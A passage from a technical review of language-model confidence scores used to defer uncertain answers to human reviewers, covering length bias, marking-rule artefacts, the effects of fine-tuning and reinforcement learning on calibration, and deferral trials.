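To measure the benefit of the correction, Vashurin and colleagues rejected the most uncertain answers first and tracked the average quality of the rest. They summarised the result as a figure that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting them in perfect order of quality. For translation, the correction raised this figure by 0.09 to 0.18 for the sequence probability, depending on the measure of quality, and by 0.02 to 0.05 for length-normalised likelihood. On GSM8K, it raised the figure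 by 0.09 for length-normalised likelihood and not at all for the sequence probability. Each score gained most where its trend with length did not match the trend in quality. For summaries, both scores gained little (0.03 and 0.01).

One of the larger improvements was in Finnish-to-English translation with Llama 3.1 8B, where the correction raised the figure for sequence probability from 0.19 to 0.47. But length-normalised likelihood reached 0.52 without correction, so a team that knows its task may do as well by choosing the right formula at the start.

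The method assumes that the trends are straight lines and that someone knows whether quality depends on length. A line fitted to translations would be wrong for mathematics, so a system that handles both needs a line for each. The corrected value can also be negative or above 1, so an operator has to recalibrate it before comparing it with a threshold derived from the costs of review and error.

### When the marking rule also depends on length

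All of these results depend on marking the answers right or wrong, or grading their quality, and automatic scores can themselves vary with answer length. When Vashurin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate from Lithuanian, one automatic quality measure showed no clear trend with length, while a related measure rose with it.

The consequences for AUROC are the subject of the study by Santilli and colleagues. They tested eight uncertainty methods, including the sequence probability, perplexity, measures based on several sampled answers, and small classifiers trained on the model's internal state. Four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, each in "a single brief but complete sentence". The researchers then held the answers and the uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the rule for marking answers correct. They compared seven rules:

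- three that count words shared with a reference answer (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the SQuAD F1 score)
- two that compare numerical representations of the texts (BERTScore and SentenceBERT)
- two that use another language model as the judge (AlignScore, and a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model)

Answer length affects scores that are based on counting words. The usual form of ROUGE-L combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. Studies that mark answers this way have used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. The longer answer is also correct, but it passes at 0.1 and fails at 0.5.

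If a marking rule wrongly fails long answers more often than short ones, a score that falls with length will appear to detect errors. Suppose 50 short answers each have a score of 0.80, 50 long answers each have a score of 0.20, and 40 answers in each group are correct. The score contains no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the marking rule wrongly fails 20 of the 40 correct long answers. It then passes 40 short and 20 long answers and fails 10 short and 30 long ones, which gives a measured AUROC of 0.71. With the same marks, an equally uninformative score that rises with length would have a measured AUROC of 0.29 and would appear worse than chance.

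Random marking errors do less damage. Santilli and colleagues work out the case in which errors have no connection with the score, and their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers marked right that are actually right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that are actually wrong. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. The multiplier is the same for every uncertainty method, so they all look worse, but their order stays the same apart from chance variation. If the marking errors depend on something that also affects the score, the methods no longer share a multiplier, and their order can change.

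In the experiment, the ranking of sequence probability, perplexity and the trained classifiers did vary greatly with the marking rule. As a check, the researchers also treated answer length as an uncertainty score. Length alone was competitive with the real methods under the word-counting and text-comparison rules, but it came last when language models did the marking.

To find out which scoring rules to trust, the researchers had four people compare each of 450 Qwen2.5-7B answers, 150 from each of three datasets, with its reference answer. The two language-model judges agreed with people best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the whole reference appears in the answer. Length doesn't affect this version's score, but an answer that lists several candidates can easily pass. The ranking of the uncertainty methods was more stable under these three rules. Most of the other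 rules agreed poorly with people, and the best cut-off varied from one dataset to another.

A deferral team that marks its test set by word overlap could easily conclude that a low sequence probability identifies errors, when it mainly identifies answers written as full sentences. Reviewers would then receive many correct answers. Language-model judges are a better choice, but Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge's errors may be correlated with the confidence score if the same model produces both. They recommend checking any judge against human marks before using it on a new task.

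### Mathematics, where length predicts errors

Length looks quite different in an experiment by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, who tested uncertainty scores on three sets of mathematics problems. Their software checked whether the final answer was numerically or symbolically equal to the known solution, so a marking rule that favours short answers can't explain what they found. For Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC values were:

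| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Sequence probability | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Length alone, shorter counted as safer | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

GSM8K has the easiest problems and DeepScaleR the hardest. On the two harder sets, the length-normalised score was only slightly better than chance, and counting tokens worked far better. Normalisation had the same effect with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Its error rate on MATH500 was 51.4% overall, 27.7% in the half of the problems with the highest sequence probability, and 48.9% in the half with the highest length-normalised likelihood, which is hardly better than choosing half of the problems at random.

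Sequence probability beat length alone on all three sets, so token probabilities add some information beyond length. The gain was modest on MATH500, where Llama-3.2-1B was right on 43.7% of the half with the highest sequence probability and 41.9% of the half with the shortest answers, compared with 25.6% overall.

Answer length also affects another confidence score, Self-Certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Averaged over tokens, it had an AUROC of 0.71 on MATH500. The score is never negative, so when Zhang and colleagues summed it instead, longer answers got higher confidence and AUROC fell to 0.24. The sum had become little more than a token count, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.76, the same as length alone.

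This ablation also shows that most of the apparent advantage of Zhang and colleagues' measure came from not dividing by length. Their measure adds up, over all tokens, the uncertainty that results from small random changes to the model's weights. On MATH500 with the smaller model, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.55 for length-normalised likelihood, the baseline in their main comparison. Plain sequence probability scored 0.79 without any changes to the weights.

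The prompt probably strengthened the link between length and difficulty. It specified a concise solution for problems of one or two steps and a step-by-step format for problems with more steps, so harder problems were supposed to get longer answers. Length might predict errors less well with a prompt that specifies the same format for every problem.

### Difficulty or wording

The mathematics results and those of Santilli and colleagues are compatible, because length had a different cause in each. When every answer is one sentence, a longer one usually just states the same fact in more words. In a mathematical solution, extra length often means extra steps, and each step can go wrong. If every step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step solution is right 82% of the time and a hundred-step solution 13% of the time. The product of token probabilities is calculated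 the same way, so it suits answers that any wrong part can spoil but misjudges those in which most tokens are a matter of phrasing.

The case for length normalisation also depends on whether the answers respond to the same question. Zhang and colleagues kept it for choosing among many sampled solutions to one problem. The difficulty is then constant, so a longer solution is weaker evidence of a hard problem. Deferral compares answers to different questions, so normalisation can discard useful evidence about difficulty.

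None of these experiments lengthened an answer while keeping its content the same. Length varied because the questions, the tasks or the model's habits varied, and the researchers inferred its effect on the score from the pattern. An operator can test this more directly by asking for the same facts once as a phrase and once as a full sentence. If the score changes but the accuracy doesn't, the change in score is an artefact.

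### One threshold for short and long answers

Consider a support system that writes 500 answers of ten tokens and 500 of a hundred, with every token at 0.98. With the product and a threshold of 0.50, it accepts all the short answers and defers all the long ones. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The value of this policy depends on where the errors are:

| | Errors in short answers | Errors in long answers | Accepted-error rate |
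|---|---|---|---|
| Length reflects wording | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 10% |
| Length reflects difficulty | 10 of 500 | 90 of 500 | 2% |

In the first case, the policy is no better than deferring half the answers at random. In the second, it catches 90 of the 100 errors. The scores are identical in both cases, so the operator has to check answers to find out which case applies. The geometric mean would give all 1,000 answers the same score, so it could not be used to choose which ones to defer in either case.

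A system whose answers vary in length therefore needs its accuracy checked separately for short and long answers, and often needs a separate threshold for each. Measuring AUROC within each length band also shows whether the score can separate correct from incorrect answers of similar length. These checks require a larger sample. If a team divides 1,000 checked answers equally into five bands, each has 200. Ten errors in a band would suggest an error rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%.

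When one part of an answer is decisive, such as a dose or a verdict, a developer can avoid much of the problem by having the model write that part in a separate field and scoring only that field. The score then doesn't depend on how much explanation follows, though any reasoning the model writes before the field can still change the field's probability. This is harder to do for a page of medical advice, because it makes many claims and each would need its own score and check.

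## Controlled experiments: how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the score

Even if an operator keeps the prompt and answer format fixed, the scores can change when the developer trains the model further. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI added that later training on human feedback had made this calibration worse. Newer experiments show that the effect of further training depends on what the training rewards.

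### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Instruction-tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks the user's messages and the model's replies. Earlier comparisons changed the template along with the model, so they could not tell which of the two had caused the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated them. They tested six open models on MMLU, each as a base model, as an instruction-tuned model without the template, and as an instruction-tuned model with it. These are the results for the models with the smallest and largest rises in ECE from instruction tuning:

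| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| | Instruction-tuned, no template | 78.6% | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| | Instruction-tuned, with template | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| | Instruction-tuned, no template | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| | Instruction-tuned, with template | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 |

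Across all six models, instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131, and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. Training therefore caused most of the increase in ECE, though the amount varied widely between models.

For Gemma with the template, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1, which suggests that the model assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer it chose. Assigning 0.58 to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.24, much better than Gemma's 0.416. The paper describes scoring all four options, but its Brier scores fit a calculation on the chosen option alone.

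In a further experiment, the researchers inserted each of the four answer options in turn, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. P(True) averaged 0.158 higher when the answer was in the model's reply, and the verbalised percentage averaged 0.181 higher. For GPT-5.2, the differences were smaller, at 0.076 and 0.112. The model had not chosen any of these answers, which were its own only in the sense that they appeared in its reply.

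Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the ECE of P(True) by 0.098 on average across the six open models. This is an easy fix for confidence scores obtained by asking the model about a finished answer, but it doesn't change the token probabilities recorded while the model was writing. The experiment measured calibration and average confidence, not how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, so an operator would still need to check whether the fix improves that ranking.

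### Why the training objective matters

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations for overconfidence after training on human preferences. Leng and colleagues (2025) traced it to the reward models that grade outputs during training, which often gave confident answers higher grades whether or not they were right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) described a "preference collapse", in which training moves probability onto the preferred answer and away from alternatives that could also be correct.

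A reward for correctness can cause a similar collapse even if the grading is perfect. Suppose a moderation model can't distinguish among a group of posts, 70% of which are unsafe. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of p, the two common training objectives are:

- **SFT:** the average loss is −(0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.7.
- **RLVR:** with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1.

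SFT uses the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, while the RLVR reward favours certainty, as the absolute difference did in the earlier forecasting example.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* and compare the two objectives on questions that divide people. In one dataset, many people judged whether a conversation was safe. The researchers measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the share of people choosing each answer, where 0 is a perfect match. For Qwen3.5-4B, the distance was 0.038 before this training, 0.021 after SFT and 0.129 after reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward.

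Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem with a different reward. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the probability the model gave to its sampled answer from the usual reward of 1 or 0. In the moderation example, where p is the probability the model gives to "unsafe", sampling "unsafe" earns 0.7 − p on average, and sampling "safe" earns 0.3 − (1 − p) = p − 0.7. At p = 0.9, "unsafe" earns −0.2 and "safe" earns +0.2, so training lowers p. At p = 0.7, both earn 0, so training does not change p on average.

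On average, this reward changes the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score. In three runs of *SanSi*, ECE was 0.064–0.093 with this reward and 0.079–0.100 with supervised training, and accuracy was about 72% with both. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a developer who knows the right label can train on the scoring rule directly, with less random variation. Reinforcement learning is useful when only the outcome of the chosen action is known. For example, if the model sends a message to the wrong department, the developer learns that the choice was wrong but not which department was right.

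### Supervised fine-tuning against RLVR

Yaldiz and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR on three sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 commonsense questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 items from OpenAI's moderation dataset, and used the decision-token probability as the score. The starting point was the released Qwen3, which had already been through instruction tuning and is therefore not a base model. The smallest model had these results:

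| Version | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense ECE | Moderation accuracy | Moderation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 67.5% | 0.299 | 82.2% | 0.162 |
| After SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 83.7% | 0.035 |
| After RLVR | 73.7% | 0.244 | 87.8% | 0.122 |

The researchers also tested the models on one more dataset per task, which they had not used for training. SFT gave a lower ECE than RLVR in all 12 combinations of model size and dataset, while RLVR gave higher accuracy in 11.

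RLVR reduced ECE on the commonsense questions from 0.299 to 0.244 because the model got more answers right, not because it became less confident. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which comes to about 97% before RLVR and 98% after it.

In this comparison, the RLVR models reasoned before deciding, while the SFT models learned to give the decision directly, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the training objective. The researchers also chose the version of each model that did best on the test set, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

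### What the decision token records after reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues ran two further experiments that show how reasoning affects the score. In the first, they sampled 64 outputs per question from the released models. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the outputs had a decision-token probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. RLVR therefore had almost no moderately confident decisions to reinforce.

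They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different decision on another item from the same dataset. The decision changed to match the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. After a reasoning trace, the decision token mostly copies the conclusion of that reasoning, even when the reasoning is about another question.

The score therefore leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model will write. The probability of an answer given the question alone is:

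P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

with one term for every possible reasoning trace. Suppose 60% of a model's traces conclude "safe" and 40% conclude "unsafe", and the decision token then repeats the conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The operator sees a score of 0.99 in every case, although the probability of "safe" given the question alone is only about 0.60. Semantic confidence would reveal the disagreement, at the usual cost of many samples.

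Other experiments support this explanation. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly asked a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) the same question, leaving its earlier reasoning and answers in the prompt. After one round, the probability the model gave its answer rose to almost 1. On a set of questions about images, wrong answers also tended to score higher when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

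*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a single sentence in the reasoning usually moves a model's confidence in its final answer from about where it would be without reasoning to about its final level. Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. A score taken from the decision token is measured well after that point.

### Whether the ranking survives

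An overconfident model can still rank its errors below its right answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B with RLVR and averaging the results over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Measure | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, token-based score | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC, token-based score | 0.796 | 0.749 |
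| AUROC, verbalised confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

After training, token probabilities were slightly worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones but remained useful, while verbalised confidence came close to chance. The token-based AUROC fell on four of the five sets and rose on the other. ECE again fell as accuracy rose, but a separate measure restricted to overconfident bins worsened from 0.312 to 0.362. On three programming tests, AUROC was higher after RLVR, so RLVR does not always worsen the ranking.

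The scores themselves moved much more than the ranking. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the average score rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. (Ma and colleagues define the score as the sequence probability, but such high values for long solutions suggest that they normalised it for length.)

Suppose an operator had set a threshold of 0.90 before this training, with the system deferring any answer that scored 0.90 or below. After training, the average score was 0.98, and no score can exceed 1, so at most 20% of the answers could score 0.90 or below (0.02 / 0.10). The system would accept at least 80% of the answers. Since 57.5% of all answers were wrong, at least about 47% of the accepted ones would be wrong, even if every deferred answer were an error.

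Training on human preferences can do more damage to methods that compare several sampled answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often ten answers to a question all had the same meaning, grouping them by shared word pairs. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B, this happened on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned one. But it was only 0.5% for a Llama-based model trained with both preference data and RLVR, so the effect depends on the details of the training.

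When all ten sampled answers agree, semantic confidence is 1 whether they are right or wrong. In Liu's main test, this happened on 40% of 790 questions about common misconceptions. On those questions, measures based on sampling had an AUROC of 0.500, which is no better than chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability at each token had an AUROC of 0.603. This is weak, but it shows that token probabilities can retain some information about correctness even when the sampled answers all agree.

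### Training the score to be calibrated

Yaldiz and colleagues modified RLVR to correct the decision token directly. The usual reward still trains the reasoning, but a cross-entropy loss trains the decision token instead. This loss pushes the probability of a right decision towards 1, and after a wrong decision it pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability.

Compared with plain RLVR, this reduced ECE by 0.03 to 0.08 in all 12 combinations and changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. For the smallest model on the commonsense questions, ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.160 and accuracy stayed at 73.7%. SFT still had a lower ECE in that case, at 0.074.

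The loss has some overconfidence built into it. If a decision has a chance q of being right and there are K options, the probability that minimises the average loss is:

q + (1 − q) / K

With two options and a 70% chance of being right, the formula gives 0.85. The formula rises with q, so it preserves the ranking. For two options, an operator could undo the distortion by doubling the score and subtracting 1. A real model won't follow the formula exactly, so recalibrating on checked cases is safer.

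Recalibration alone also achieves much of the improvement. Yaldiz and colleagues applied isotonic regression, which uses the same pooling procedure as CORP diagrams, to the smallest model's moderation scores. This lowered ECE from 0.122 to 0.048 for the model trained with plain RLVR and from 0.087 to 0.034 for the one trained with the modified version. When they applied the same correction to a different moderation dataset, ECE fell only to 0.128 and 0.072, respectively. A correction fitted to one set of cases may therefore leave considerable error on another.

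Adding a calibration term to the reward for the whole output can reduce accuracy. RLCR, for example, subtracts the squared error of the model's verbalised confidence from the reward. Ma and colleagues found that it reached 32.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for plain RLVR with verbalised confidence. Their explanation is that calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence, but the changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise it.

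Ma and colleagues avoid this conflict by having the model write its confidence after its answer. One reward applies only to the reasoning and answer, and another only to the confidence. Across the five mathematics sets, accuracy averaged 60.8% and ECE averaged 0.128. This method improves verbalised confidence, so a system that defers based on token probabilities would have to switch to that signal. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) still uses token probability as the score, but takes it from two reserved tokens rather than the words of the answer. Training adjusts the two tokens' relative probability to match whether the answers are right.

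All of these methods aim at calibration, but deferral depends mainly on whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, therefore reward the ranking itself. Right answers earn a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one, and the reward or penalty is larger for answers ranked higher in confidence. In a large batch, the weight is about 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 2.3 at the 90th percentile, so an error at the 90th percentile is penalised over three times as heavily as one in the middle. Luo and colleagues report fewer errors among the accepted answers than with plain RLVR or RLCR, again using verbalised confidence.

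### Excellent calibration with little separation

The lowest ECE in these experiments came from a task on which errors remained hard to identify. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, trained models to predict whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. Each prompt contained between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier reactions, and the model answered 1 for a like or 0 for a dislike. The researchers used about 57,000 reactions for SFT and tested the models on about 13,800 from other readers. The larger model, Ministral 3 8B, changed as follows:

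| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.6% | 75.8% |
| ECE | 0.2004 | 0.0056 |
| Brier score | 0.294 | 0.162 |
| Average score of right answers | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Average score of wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Before SFT, the model was less accurate than a simple prediction based on each reader's past share of likes, which was right 59.0% of the time. After SFT, the score closely matched the probability that an answer was right. But the average scores of right and wrong answers were still only 0.12 apart.

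Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows that this separation is small. With 75.8% accuracy, the uncertainty term is 0.758 × 0.242 = 0.184, which is also the highest possible resolution. The ECE is low, so the reliability term must be close to 0. Subtracting the Brier score from the uncertainty term then gives a resolution of about 0.184 − 0.162 = 0.022, or 12% of the maximum.

If one error is as bad as five reviews, the best threshold is 0.80. Even the right answers score below that on average, so the system would probably send many of them to a person. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would mean fewer reviews, but answers just above it would be wrong about 30% of the time. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.825, but this measures how well the model separates likes from dislikes rather than right predictions from wrong ones.

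More training might improve the separation, but some of the uncertainty comes from the task itself. A reader may like a comment one day and ignore a similar one the next, and the prompts didn't include the articles being commented on. A calibrated score can correctly indicate that a system should handle few cases alone.

### Choosing a model and resetting the threshold

For decisions with a short list of options and enough labelled cases, SFT on the decision label is the best-supported choice. It improved both accuracy and calibration in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments and in the like-prediction study. If the task needs the extra accuracy that reasoning and RLVR provide, the developer can train a separate confidence signal or recalibrate the existing score. After a reasoning trace, the decision-token probability is close to 1 for nearly every case, so it is a poor confidence signal without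 correction.

Operators who use someone else's model will rarely find calibration results in its documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such results. Operators therefore have to measure calibration again after every update.

An update that changes few token probabilities can still move the score. If the probability of one token rises from 0.50 to 0.95 and the others stay the same, the sequence probability of the whole answer nearly doubles. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found sparse changes when it compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, on text the trained versions had written. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. SFT changed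 many more positions.

An operator can check the effect of further training by keeping a set of real cases with known answers and running the model on it before and after. If AUROC hasn't fallen and only the scores have shifted, the operator can refit the recalibration and set a new threshold, which may require few labels. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), recalibrating on 100 labelled examples reduced the ECE of a model that checks individual reasoning steps from 0.073 to 0.011. A hundred examples are far too few to confirm a very low error rate among the accepted answers, so high-stakes uses need a larger set. If AUROC has fallen, a new threshold can't restore the ranking, and the operator has to review more cases, find another score or keep the older model.

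## Deferral trials: how many errors the score catches

Reviewers have limited time, so an operator most needs to know how many errors they will find among the cases deferred to them. Deferral trials measure this directly. Researchers rank a set of marked answers by score, defer the lowest-scoring share and count the errors that remain. No person answered the deferred cases in any of the trials below. Some researchers only counted them, and others passed them to another model or a simulated expert.

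### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the accepted-error rate against coverage. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong, and the wrong answers are the sixth and the tenth when ranked from most to least confident. Accepting the top five gives an error rate of 0, accepting six gives 17%, and accepting all ten gives 20%. The area under the curve (AURC) averages these rates over every possible number of accepted answers. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, with N answers:

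AURC = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident answers

The example has an AURC of 0.075 (lower is better). A perfect ranking would put both errors last and have an AURC of 0.031, not 0, because the errors still count when the system accepts everything. Random deferral has an average AURC of 0.20, the same as the overall error rate.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, puts these three numbers on one scale:

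relative AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC)

A value of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. The example scores 0.26, so its ranking closes 74% of the gap between random and perfect deferral.

AURC penalises confident errors heavily. Among ten answers, an error in the most confident one adds 0.29 to the AURC, while an error in the least confident adds 0.01. This makes AURC better suited to deferral than AUROC, but it is still an average and depends on the model's accuracy. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an AURC of 0.0128 for a model that was right on 92.7% of 1,218 prompts. With a model that accurate, random deferral would have scored only 0.073, and the relative AURC is about 0.14.

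Random deferral is an easy baseline to beat, but answer length can be harder, as it was on the difficult mathematics problems. None of the trials that score written answers compares the score with length alone, so some of their reported success may be due to length.

### Likelihood against a trained probe

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run on an organisation's own hardware, with no larger cloud model to fall back on. It used three multiple-choice tests: 1,273 clinical exam questions (MedQA), 2,092 medical entrance questions (MedMCQA) and 906 general reasoning questions (BBH). In the "device" setting, Qwen 3.5 4B answered directly, then reasoned at length if that answer looked unreliable. The researchers ranked the final answers by several signals and deferred the lowest-ranked share.

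Their own signal came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They first fine-tuned the model to make that state more informative, using graded answers to about 2,200 BBH questions and about 10,200 questions from each medical test. Another learned signal, Self-REF confidence, uses a separately fine-tuned model that writes a special token after an answer to mark it as confident. The signal is the probability of that token.

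With no deferral, 11.3% of the BBH queries received a wrong answer. The first column below shows what remained after deferring 10% of the queries, and the others follow from it by arithmetic:

| Signal | Wrong answers left (share of all queries) | Share of errors caught | Share of deferred cases that were wrong | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 10.2% | 10% | 11% | 11.3% |
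| Self-REF confidence | 7.9% | 30% | 34% | 8.8% |
| Sequence likelihood | 7.6% | 33% | 37% | 8.4% |
| Trained probe | 4.9% | 57% | 64% | 5.4% |

Sequence likelihood caught about three times as many errors as random deferral would have, without extra generation or training. A reviewer would have found an error in about one in three deferred cases. With the probe, which also added no generated text, that rate rose to almost two in three. Likelihood and Self-REF confidence differed by about three answers out of 906, which could easily be chance.

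Under the cost-loss model, if reviewers make no mistakes, deferring 10% of queries by likelihood is cheaper than reviewing nothing or reviewing everything when an error costs as much as 2.7 to 11.8 reviews. For the probe, the range is 1.6 to 18.4. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, reviewing everything is cheaper than deferring 10% by either signal. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the benefit. If they got one in ten deferred cases wrong, deferring by likelihood would leave errors on 8.6% of queries instead of 7.6%.

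A classifier trained only on the question text could predict some of the BBH errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 for direct answers and 0.81 for reasoned ones. On MedQA, the same kind of classifier was barely better than chance, at 0.54. Alkiek and colleagues did not use this classifier to decide which questions to defer, so their BBH result can't show how much likelihood adds beyond the question type.

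They repeated the trial in a "server" setting, with four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. With 10% of questions deferred, the probe left the fewest errors in five of the six combinations of setting and test. The exception was MedMCQA on the server, where sequence likelihood left about one percentage point fewer wrong answers than the probe. The system was wrong on 39.8% of those questions, so even perfect deferral of 10% would have left errors on 29.8%. For most of the other cases, the paper plots the likelihood results only as curves and doesn't give the counts needed to calculate how many errors each review caught.

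Even a score that ranks answers well catches no errors if the threshold defers no cases. The server system deferred no questions on either medical test at the selected threshold, although it got 18.2% of one and 39.8% of the other wrong. The paper's procedure chose that threshold by weighing accuracy against waiting time, to decide when a larger model should try again, and then reused it for deferral.

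The trial also included the gap between the raw scores of the two leading option letters, a measure closely related to the decision-token probability. The software couldn't find the option letter in 13% of the BBH answers and deferred those first, so at 10% deferral, none of the deferred answers had been chosen by confidence.

### Likelihood against semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. The developer samples several answers to a question, groups those that imply each other, and computes:

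semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

If seven of ten sampled answers are "Paris" and the other three are all "Lyon", the entropy is 0.61. If the other three are different cities from one another, it is 0.94, and if all ten are "Paris", it is 0. Semantic confidence is 0.7 in the first two cases, so only entropy reflects how the other three answers are distributed.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with the average negative log probability per token, which ranks answers in the same order as length-normalised likelihood. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short-answer questions about trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). Each set had 1,000 questions, and they kept 15% of these for testing. They calculated likelihood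 from the answer itself, while semantic entropy required ten more samples per question and a second model to compare their meanings.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than likelihood in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama on the medical exams (0.690 for likelihood, 0.688 for entropy). Averaged over models, the AUROC was 0.65 for likelihood and 0.83 for entropy on trivia, 0.66 and 0.76 on biomedical questions, and 0.62 and 0.70 on medical exams.

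The averages conceal large differences between models. Combining the reported AURC values with each model's accuracy gives the approximate share of the gap between random and perfect deferral that each measure closed on the trivia questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 62% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 32% | 84% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 24% | 72% |
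| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 1% | 48% |

With Gemma, choosing cases for review by sequence-level confidence worked about as well as choosing them at random. With Ministral, it did almost as well as the score that requires generating ten more answers, and with about 150 test questions, the difference could be due to chance. An operator could not have predicted from a model's accuracy which result to expect.

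Sampling did not help when all the samples agreed, and many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of exactly 0. The third signal was a probe of the model's internal state before it starts to write. The probe was trained on 700 marked questions per set, needed no extra samples, and had a higher average AUROC than likelihood on all three sets. It separated many of Qwen's tied answers and beat semantic entropy on trivia for that model (0.89 against 0.84).

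About half of Ministral's answers to the biomedical questions were wrong. Phillips and colleagues also found that neither likelihood nor semantic entropy could bring the error rate among accepted answers below 15% without rejecting nearly all answers. Raising the threshold further could not help, because too many of the errors were among the most confident answers.

### Self-report and P(True)

Other trials test whether a model can do better by stating its confidence. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied pairs of models that debate, but first measured 14 instruction-tuned models individually, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), college-level science, hate speech detection and two datasets on whether an author supports a position, with about 1,800 to 3,000 test cases in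 each. They measured confidence in two ways, each using three generations per case. One was a length-normalised likelihood, corrected for how probable the answer was without the question. The other was the model's own rating from 0 to 10.

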